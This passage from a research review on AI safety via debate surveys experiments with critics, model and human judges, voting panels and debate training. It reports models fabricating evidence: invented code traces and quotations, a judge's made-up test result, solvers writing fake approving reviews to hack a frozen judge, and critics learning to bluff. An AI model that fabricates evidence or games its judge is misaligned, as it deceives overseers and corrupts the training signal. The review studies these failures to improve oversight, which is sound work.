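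A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 might automatically favour debate, because judges agree more often under consultancy. If half the answers are right, a judge who accepts 50% of them at random scores 0.50, but one who accepts 90% scores only 0.40. Elasky and colleagues replied that random judges with the acceptance rates they observed in the larger Qwen pairing on code would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, which explains one point of a 14-point difference. Ordinary accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points in that pairing and by about 11 in both logic pairings, but by only 2.5 for the same Qwen models on mathematics.

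### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check.

For debate to help, the critic must be better at checking answers than at producing them, and also better at checking them than the judge. Every debater on code and logic met the first condition, including those whose debates brought no benefit. On code, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at checking than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was better by only 0.7 points.

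One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node is a child of the root. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was below n, so it would attempt some impossible requests. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples given with the problem and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge rederived this minimum and tried a case that neither debater had tested, three nodes with a sum of 3. The program built a tree whose sum was 5, so the judge rejected the program.

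A gpt-oss judge rejected a correct objection on the basis of evidence it had invented. The critic noted that the program gave the wrong result for an input of 0, where the answer should be 1. The judge included this input in a table of test results and wrote that the program had a special case for it and printed 1. The program has no such case and prints 4, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

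In the three code and logic pairings where debate helped, judges did some checking of their own in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts. With a critic, the gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31%, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. The model Claude Opus classified the transcripts for these figures, and no person had checked its labels.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first. Both conditions failed in the same two of the five pairings, so the experiments can't separate their effects. Other figures suggest that even the better judges mostly follow the critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Critics are more often wrong on hard questions, which may explain part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge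 largely accepts the critic's view without checking it. A judge that does this would benefit from a good critic but have little protection against a deceptive one.

A stronger judge gains less from debate. When the researchers replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model on code, the judge's score with the answer alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801, but its score after a debate barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3. Simplifying the prompt with the original judge also reduced the advantage, to 7 points. The critic's own verdicts score about 0.86, so the critic's ability seems to limit how well a judge can do after a debate.

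### False objections to correct answers

Nobody told these critics to deceive, but they sometimes produced false evidence. They objected to 1% to 3% of correct answers in the logic tasks. On code, the two larger critics objected to 4% to 5% of correct programs, and the smallest objected to 16%.

In one case, a critic claimed to trace a correct program line by line but left out the step that lowers a counter after each pass. Its trace ended at −1, but the program prints 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated its trace. The trace was invented evidence about a program the judge could see in full. Elasky and colleagues suggest that such traces are convincing to a judge that doesn't run the code, whereas a false rule about a grid puzzle is hard to reconcile with the worked examples.

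These rates may understate the danger from a hostile critic, because the instructions described the exchange as collaborative and a critic that rejected a correct answer would lose. The commenter on the post called the format a "scaffolded grader" and argued that research on scalable oversight should test real opponents.

Faulty labels can also make a judge look easier to fool than it is. In an earlier experiment by the same group, judges seemed to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate and 30% when they saw only the answer. The group traced this to errors in the tests and problem descriptions. An automated review then flagged 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task was to produce a series covering every day in a range, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January that gives ten days, but the correct result according to the test was nine. Both debaters' programs returned ten, so the judge's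 approval was scored as a mistake.

### Rebuttals and extra advocates

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in the three code and logic pairings where debate helped. Judges gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of questions. The rebuttals did change the smallest judge's verdicts on code, turning 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but its score did not improve. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one. These results concern single verdicts, and rebuttals may still matter when models are trained on the outcome.

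A second consultant did not work as a substitute for the critic. On code, adding a consultant that independently wrote and defended another answer did not significantly change the larger Qwen judge's score, and it lowered the smaller Qwen judge's score by 5.6 points.

### The reward for arguing the true side

Judge accuracy depends partly on how often the stronger model chooses to argue for the truth. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) therefore propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the true answer:

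Agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that one in a separate run. The two need not add up to 1. A score of zero means that the model does as well by lying as by telling the truth.

Compare two invented judges, each of which accepts an answer with the probability it reports:

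| | Trusting judge | Checking judge |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the true answer when the model argues for it | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Belief in the false answer when the model argues for it | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Agent score difference | 0 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy if the model argues for the truth 95% of the time | 94% | 80% |
| Accuracy if it does so 50% of the time | 50% | 75% |

When the model is mostly honest, the trusting judge is more accurate but gives the model no reason to stay honest. The measures of accuracy and incentive cannot conflict in this way when two copies of the same model debate simultaneously, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy has the true answer, so p(false) is 1 − p(true).

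The logarithmic version also has a weakness, because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A judge with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets the same score as one with 0.2 and 0.05, although the second rejects most true answers.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used a version based on squared errors, with a maximum score of 2. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, a judge answering alone 1.24, and a judge who read one argument for one side 1.23. Consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37. They conclude that a judge who can question the model is easier to manipulate. The instructions may also have contributed to the low score, because only the consultants were told that their arguments did not need to be correct. This explicitly allowed them to invent evidence, but the test did not measure how often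 they did.

### Wider capability gaps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how debate would fare as the debaters become more able than the judge. They gave every model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, using the Elo system from chess. If the judge's rating is G and the debaters' is H, the judge succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

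This gives 50% when the ratings are equal, 36% when the judge is 100 points behind and 9% when it is 400 behind.

On a set of questions about common misconceptions, models with higher general ability were better judges, but their ratings as debaters were about the same as those of less able models. This is encouraging because it suggests that improving the debaters need not make the judge's task harder. On one of the three other sets of questions, however, ability made little difference in either role.

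Engels and colleagues then modelled a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 90% of the time succeed together only 81% of the time. With a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, and less often as the model under oversight gets stronger. This is far above the 9% for a judge 400 points behind in the debate itself, but barely better than guessing between two answers. They also assumed that the debaters oppose each other, so the estimates would not apply if the debaters cooperated to mislead the judge.

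### Stronger advocates and sincere ones

Debate usually pits equally able models against each other. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested what happens when one side has the better advocate. The study used 15 appeal cases on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides, and other models decided the cases.

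*Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* (Legal Futures) reports that, across 20 judge models, the stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the most uneven match-ups. If the advocates argue each side equally often, a judge who ignored their skill would side with the stronger one half the time. These cases have no agreed right answer, so we can't tell from the results how many verdicts were mistakes. Suttle and Lillis stress that a better argument should sometimes persuade a judge.

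The figures still suggest what could happen if a dishonest debater were more skilled than an honest one. Suppose a judge would give the true answer a 75% probability, or odds of 3 to 1, if the debaters were equally skilled. A 71% win rate corresponds to odds of about 2.4 to 1 for the stronger debater. If that advantage carried over to questions with a right answer and divided the judge's odds by 2.4, the probability the judge gives the true answer would fall to about 55%. A 90% win rate, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, would lower it to 25%.

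If models argue less well for things they don't believe, a lying debater might be at a disadvantage even against an equally able opponent. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They put about 300 such questions to four models, five times each and again in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model's view was stable. The models then debated before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sometimes defending their own view and sometimes the opposite.

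All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. This may be because the judge often shared those beliefs. It chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were debating, and models from different companies may hold similar views on moral questions.

However, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the models' beliefs, it rated those against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and examples, so the amount of evidence in an argument is not a sign that the model believes it. Carro and colleagues did not test whether the evidence was genuine.

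When the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six match-ups between models. Kovařík and Carey treat such dependence on speaking order as a warning that a debate is not tracking the truth. Kenton and colleagues, whose questions had right answers, found no significant difference in accuracy between speaking in turn and speaking simultaneously.

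### Identical agents with the same evidence

In the successful critic experiments, the judge had a more able model's assessment. A discussion among copies of one model that all read the same evidence adds neither greater ability nor new information. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) studied such a panel, in which three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat took the roles of sceptic, advocate and subject expert. They voted independently on whether a text supported a claim, then read each other's arguments and voted again.

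On six sets totalling 1,950 examples, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above a single judge's to 4.4 points below. The single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge instead, the largest gain became a small loss.

Ji distinguishes two ways a discussion could help. It could add evidence or an inference missing from the first round, or it could recalibrate the panel, making it more or less willing to accept claims on the same evidence. Most of Ji's findings point to recalibration. Second-round arguments were typically very close in meaning to first-round arguments. On model-written answers based on retrieved documents, the panel accepted about 45% of unsupported claims, compared with 56% for the single judge, but its rejection rate for supported claims was also 7 percentage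 points higher. A single judge might get similar results by applying a stricter standard.

Further discussion adds little because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Across all six sets, the advocate's and the expert's errors correlated at 0.86, and the sceptic's errors correlated with theirs at 0.52 and 0.65. By the formula used earlier for juries, three votes with these correlations are worth about 1.3 independent ones. Two matching votes also settled the verdict before the sceptic's veto could apply, so the two most similar agents could outvote the one most likely to notice something different.

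Rewriting the agents' instructions did not remove this limit. The best of seven alternative sets of instructions corrected seven of 120 test cases, and the panel had previously abstained on all seven. The panel failed on 49 cases under every set of instructions.

Ji planted no false evidence, but a forged passage in the shared text would reach all three agents, and none of them would have another source to compare it with. Ji suggests giving agents different models, documents or tools, though the study tested none of these.

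## Experiments comparing human judges with model judges

Debate has sometimes improved model judges' verdicts and sometimes made them worse. The harm could come from debate itself or from the way models judge, and one way to find out is to show people and models the same debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports such an experiment, with 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models.

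### The same debates before people and models

The debates covered 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained the existing market. The false one is that the country funded exploratory research and then concluded such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements over three rounds, in turns of at most 100 words.

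The debater defending the false statement also had to argue as if nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. While its opponent cited Concorde's commercial service, this debater wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The false side often had to deny plain facts in this way. No program checked either side's claims, and the researchers did not measure how much evidence the debaters invented.

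Before reading a debate, each person chose between two general views (for instance, whether supersonic aircraft exist), then between the two specific statements, and rated their confidence. Afterwards they chose a statement again. The researchers kept the numbers of people with right and wrong general views roughly equal. Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among 80 others who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

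The debate and consultancy groups began ten points apart and ended nine points apart, and with so few people, chance could easily produce the final gap. The direction in which people changed their answers is better evidence for debate. After a debate, 19 people had switched to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one, compared with 16 and 18 after a consultancy.

The models started much higher, probably because their training data included many of the facts. The table shows how the larger models performed as judges without assigned beliefs.

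| Judge | Accuracy before debate | After debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.30% | 57.61% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
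| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

Of the changes in the models' accuracy, only GPT-5.2's gain was significant (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's loss was close to significant (p = 0.068), and the model lost about as much accuracy after a consultancy.

A judge who starts at 41% accuracy has more mistakes to correct and fewer right answers to lose than one who starts at 85%. If a debate corrects a fraction *a* of wrong answers and overturns a fraction *b* of right ones, accuracy rises only if it starts below *a* / (*a* + *b*). For the people in this experiment, that threshold is about 77%. If they had started at Claude's 85% and changed their minds at the same rates, their accuracy would have fallen by about four percentage points.

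By these rates, GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models made better use of the debates than people did, GPT-4o did about as well, and only Claude did worse. Some counts are small, and the questions a strong model gets wrong may be harder than those a layperson gets wrong. Still, much of the contrast between people and models comes from differences in their accuracy before the debates.

Three small open models were less accurate after the debates. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, the only significant drop among the three. Its accuracy after the debates was 67.7% when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second.

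To lower the models' starting accuracy, the researchers also instructed them to hold either the right or the wrong general view. All five larger models then started near 50%. Debate raised GPT-4o to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1%, both significant gains, but the other three barely changed. When told to hold the wrong view, GPT-5.2 corrected only 6 of its 165 wrong answers, while people who actually held the wrong view corrected 13 of 36. GPT-5.2's low correction rate may reflect following instructions more than reluctance to change its answers, because the instructions asked a model to answer from its assigned perspective, although they also allowed it to change its mind for strong reasons.

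### Panels of people and panels of models

The researchers also tested whether several judges do better than one. After the experiments, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both increases). The weighted rule gave the right answer in only two more groups than the simple majority. Individual judges in the experiments these people came from averaged about 59% after a debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate and a smaller part from voting.

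Weighting verdicts by confidence can help because more confident people were more often right. In the human experiments that measured confidence, 61% of all verdicts after a debate were correct, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups of two to four people while their confidence kept rising.

No rule for combining verdicts significantly raised the accuracy of model panels above its pre-debate level. In tests with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, half of the panels had a majority instructed to hold the wrong view. Accuracy rose after debate from 50.5% to 53.8% with majority voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted voting, but fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when the copies had to reach agreement. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three, which fits Kohli's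 estimate that nine model judges are equivalent to about two independent votes.

In these uniform panels, outvoted judges yielded to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong (25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three, and 16.5% against 8.6% in panels of seven). Neither gap is significant by itself. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed five models and gave each judge a different demographic profile. With seven judges, 11.1% of outvoted judges who were right yielded, compared with 27.8% of those who were wrong. These mixed panels lost three points of accuracy during the debate, but discussion then raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of mixing profiles.

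*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested what happens when every judge on a panel sees the same false signal. Six open models decided whether texts were harmful after reading a message in which simulated colleagues either all gave the wrong verdict or all abstained. When the colleagues abstained, the average judge flagged 56.5% of harmless texts as harmful, and the panel's majority vote flagged 43%. When the colleagues gave the wrong verdict, these rates rose to 87.5% and 100%.

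This could have happened without the judges' errors becoming more correlated. Even when judges err independently, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge if the judges are usually wrong, and more accurate only if they are usually right. On harmful texts, the false message raised the average judge's false acceptance rate from 8.2% to 22.1%, but most judges were still right, so the panel's rate rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. The models also followed pushes towards "unsafe" about 75% of the time and pushes towards "safe" only 17% of the time, so the result might be quite different on a task where caution doesn't favour one answer.

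### Persuasion without fabrication

People can still be manipulated, even though they did better in debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one of 68 debates about detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the stories and learned the facts from the debaters.

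In 64 of the debates, one side argued manipulatively, using anchoring (making an early piece of information dominate), logical fallacies, jargon or sheer length. Liu and colleagues assigned this style sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the other side, which separates the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

The manipulative styles moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). On a question that would otherwise split people evenly, about 59% would choose that side. If the liar uses the style, the false acceptance rate rises by roughly the same amount. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

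Liu and colleagues told both debaters to use only facts from the story, so the experiment did not test fabricated evidence. The debaters could mislead only through selection, interpretation and style. The researchers tried each manipulated debate on six model judges, kept it only if it moved at least one of them towards the manipulative side and none away, and rewrote the debates that failed. Because people saw only debates that had already worked on a model, the 8.6-point figure is not an estimate for manipulative arguments in general, and the experiment can't show whether people are easier or harder to sway than models.

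People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That gap is larger than the effect of the manipulative styles, but speaking order may not have caused it. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the culprit may have been easier to identify in the stories where the accusing side spoke first.

Noticing the manipulation may offer some protection. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulating side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, Liu and colleagues asked about this only after the verdict, and people may be quicker to see manipulation in a side they have already rejected. Participants who explained their verdict with physical evidence, rather than motive or opportunity, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave an explanation. Nobody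 has tested whether telling judges to focus on such evidence would improve their verdicts.

### Trusting a model that is usually right

In a debate with assigned sides, a judge knows that one debater must be wrong, but in practice people often judge a single answer from a model they expect to be right. *Confirmation bias* examined this second situation with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions with two possible answers about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. For each question, they saw its answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online.

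Researching GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it, even when it was wrong. One participant, having found nothing that contradicted the answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right if the searcher doesn't know where to look. GPT-4 also gave half the participants a list of questions to research. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of these suggestions were likely to lead a layperson to the right one.

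Participants with these suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all its answers without any research would have done just as well.

An earlier experiment in the same project was closer to debate. In *Confirmation bias*, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about similar problems, half of them after reading arguments for both answers. Accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference that was not significant. But the arguments made people more accurate on the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong. Those who read the arguments also moved less towards the model's answer overall, so the arguments may have worked partly by making people more sceptical.

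In both experiments, the model's false answers were ordinary mistakes. A model acting to get its answer accepted could also supply false sources or suggest research that avoids the contradicting evidence, which would make searching for a contradiction even less informative.

### Where model judges did better than people

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on 121 claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim and could cite reference sources. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with gains of about seven points in both groups. After consultancy, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

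People did worse than the consultancy average when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. In these 230 sessions, the share of people choosing the wrong answer rose from 39% to 63%. In 140 of them, the person began with the right answer, and the consultant talked them out of it about half the time. After a debate, people chose the wrong answer 30% of the time.

Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o as an ordinary judge was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as people. When they gave it profiles that matched the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19, its accuracy rose to 77.3% if the debaters did not know the profile and 78.5% if they did. By contrast, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that assigning GPT-4o a belief lowered its accuracy after a debate from 84.8% to 60.9%.

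The assigned beliefs probably explain much of this disagreement. A judge told to believe that supersonic aircraft have never existed can hardly accept that a country banned them from carrying passengers. That belief almost settles the question, and half of these judges had the wrong one. They also had instructions not to use their general knowledge. A profile sceptical of vaccines or masks does much less to settle a specific question, such as whether homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. It is less clear why the profiles helped at all, but the two results show that a model's performance as a judge can change by many points depending on how its role is described.

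The task also matters, because debate helps more when it supplies facts the judge lacks. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the stories were hidden from the judges, and model judges started near chance and improved a lot with debate. On the science questions, the models could already answer most questions correctly, so the debates added little and could easily move them away from a correct answer. People had more to learn from the debates because most of them did not know the answers.

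But new facts are not enough if they are misleading. Liu and colleagues' judges knew nothing about the stories beforehand, yet their accuracy averaged only about 52%. The innocent suspect in each debate was the one readers of the original story had most often mistaken for the culprit, so the side accusing that suspect had many genuine but misleading clues to present. In Khan and colleagues' debates, by contrast, judges could often settle the question with a verified quotation.

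## Training experiments: what models learn when a weaker judge rewards them

In most of the experiments so far, the judge's verdict had no effect on the models that argued, but training uses the verdict to change them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, each answer gets a score, and the kinds of answer that scored well become more likely next time. If the scores come from a judge, training reinforces whatever answers that judge accepts, including those that exploit weaknesses nobody thought to test.

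Training can make a rare misleading trick common. Suppose a model uses the trick in 1% of its answers, and the judge accepts 90% of answers with the trick and 60% of those without it. A test of the untrained model would give an acceptance rate of 60.3%, so nobody would notice the trick. If each round of training reweights the two kinds of answer in proportion to their acceptance rates, the odds that an answer contains the trick grow by a factor of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 per round. The trick appears in 57% of answers after 12 rounds and 97% after 20.

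In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win debates and reported that judges became more accurate. Their debaters were assigned sides, which were wrong half the time, so the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own. Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026.

### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights were fixed throughout training. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

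The researchers compared three protocols. In the baseline, a solver wrote a solution and the judge read it. In the second, a critic attacked the solution before the judge voted. In the third, the solver could also reply to the critic. One model played both solver and critic under different instructions, and neither the judge nor the opponent saw a player's private reasoning. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, so a solver with six votes earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement, except in one run where an automatic answer check replaced the judge to provide a ceiling.

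After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They would count the protocol as working if the solver's first answers were correct, even if the critic lied. On this view, false evidence from the critic does harm only if it stops the solver from learning.

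In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's Matthews coefficient fell steadily, which Kenton and colleagues define as hacking. With a critic, the coefficient stayed high for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was only about two points higher than in the baseline, but this was enough to close 45% of the gap to the ceiling.

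This percentage is much less certain than the direction of the result. It would be 23% if debate's true peak were at the lower end of its 95% interval (73.69% instead of 74.74%), and 66% if the ceiling were at the lower end of its own interval (75.85% instead of 77.30%). The ceiling comes from a single run. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent.

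The lasting accuracy matters more in practice than the higher peak, because on tasks without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training. But debate takes longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trains the solver and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable.

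### Endorsements that the solver wrote for itself

Without a critic, the solver learned to invent evidence by inserting comments that approved its solution, written as if by the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%.

In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a secretary's pile one at a time during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed the eighth letter by lunch, and the solver must count the possible typing orders for after lunch. The solver assumed that the ninth letter always comes first in the afternoon, so it counted only the possible sets of earlier letters still in the pile and got 2⁷ = 128. The correct count is 704, because the secretary may have typed the ninth letter before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are done.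 After its calculation, the solver wrote several imaginary reviews, including "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob is the critic's name and this run had no critic. The judge repeated the faulty assumption and accepted the answer.

Brown, Pahwa and their co-workers had planted a similar endorsement to see whether it would sway a judge. Here the tactic emerged during training without instruction. As it emerged, the judge's visible reply shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

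Tricks of this kind also carry over easily to new questions. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the gap between results on training problems and on new ones widened a lot for the model trained with the automatic check, but only a little for the one trained with the judge. They suggest that a judge makes much the same errors on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question. If the judge is easy to fool on a few questions, that could therefore affect the model's behaviour on many others.

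The set-up blocked one kind of invented evidence. The judge's instructions warned that the solver might cite results that don't exist, and told the judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it. Such a rule could not be used for tasks where honest answers need outside sources.

### What the critic learned

With the standard judge, the critic mostly pointed out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify. One solution relied on there being three positive numbers whose product was 1 and whose sum was about 3.62. The critic objected that no such numbers could satisfy the solver's own equation at that value. The judge worked through the objection, found that the three numbers would have to be equal and so add up to 3, and rejected the solution.

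The critic also learned to quibble over the wording of problems and almost stopped admitting that a solution was correct. Training produced this behaviour whether the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, or to present the strongest evidence against the solution. The reward overrode the instruction to be honest because a critic gets almost no reward for endorsing a correct answer.

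Fabrication became routine when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by taking away its step-by-step reasoning. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, including invented quotations and false claims that the solver had misread the problem. Almost all of its valid objections were to copying errors. They did not count the fabrications or measure how often they succeeded, so the experiment gives no false acceptance rate for invented quotations.

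A rebuttal helped this weaker judge. Its coefficient held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither, and the solver's accuracy followed the same order. With both, the solver was nearly as accurate as it was under the standard judge with a critique alone. The solver used its rebuttal partly to shout back in capitals and make accusations, but the judge returned to the mathematical details. Rebuttals did not help the standard judge. Similarly, removing them from the prompted debates rarely changed the result.

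This fits the type of false evidence, because the solver can immediately point out that a quotation from its own solution is invented, and the judge can confirm this by checking the solution. This defence would be weaker under an information gap.

The critic's bluffing was not due to ignorance alone, since training can favour a bluff even if the critic can recognise the truth. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained the critic with the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. This may be because the judge's votes were too noisy or because the judge rarely changed its first opinion.

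The judge's task was also harder than in the proofs about debate, where a single false step settles the dispute. Here the solver won if its final answer was right, even if its reasoning was flawed. A judge that found a flaw still had to work out the correct answer to know whether the solver should win.

### Why critiques needed a word limit

These results depend on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that increased the further a critique went over. In preliminary runs without this limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed.

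If the critic always wins, the reward r is close to 0 for every solution, so a right answer gets no more reward than a wrong one and the solver has nothing to learn from. The critic has an advantage because it can read the solution before adapting its attack, while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack.

A word limit prevents bluffing by sheer length, but it also restricts honest critics. A subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, and a critic that can't explain it may do better with a short false claim. The limit also did not remove the incentive to bluff. With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

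Other changes to the baseline did not help. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions sped up hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Debates with a fixed critic, or with draws allowed, did no better than having no critic.

### Players told to mislead

In another set of runs, the researchers told the solver to hide a subtle mistake that changed its final answer. Early in training it followed the instruction, sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Accuracy started much lower than usual but recovered to a similar peak, with or without a critic, because solving the problem was an easier way to win votes than defending a wrong answer. In the baseline, the solver stopped following the instruction within about the first 20% of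 training and then began to hack the judge like any other solver.

Training did not correct a misleading critic in the same way. In an experiment with the weakened judge, the researchers told both players to mislead and allowed the critic to fabricate. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout, and the judge's verdicts got worse because it believed them. The solver's peak accuracy was still about the same as in a debate with ordinary instructions.

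The reward explains the difference between the players. It discourages the solver from following an instruction to be wrong, at least while the judge can recognise many wrong answers. But the critic's reward and instruction both encourage it to invent faults in correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild stress test because the players were only instructed to mislead and had no settled aim of their own. They add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try to win. Two models that already shared an aim could cooperate to fool the judge, which the experiment did not test.

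### Better answers from a judge that gets worse

Another 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, had less reassuring results. It trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on hard school-competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The solver's accuracy rose in every run. It rose least when the judge alone rewarded the solver and most when an automatic check did, and both versions of debate fell between the two.

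But in the longer debate, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 steps of training, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional terms. It also learned to call the solution correct in its first turn and denounce it in its final one, when the solver could no longer reply. The same attacks also swayed a judge as capable as the debaters, but more gradually.

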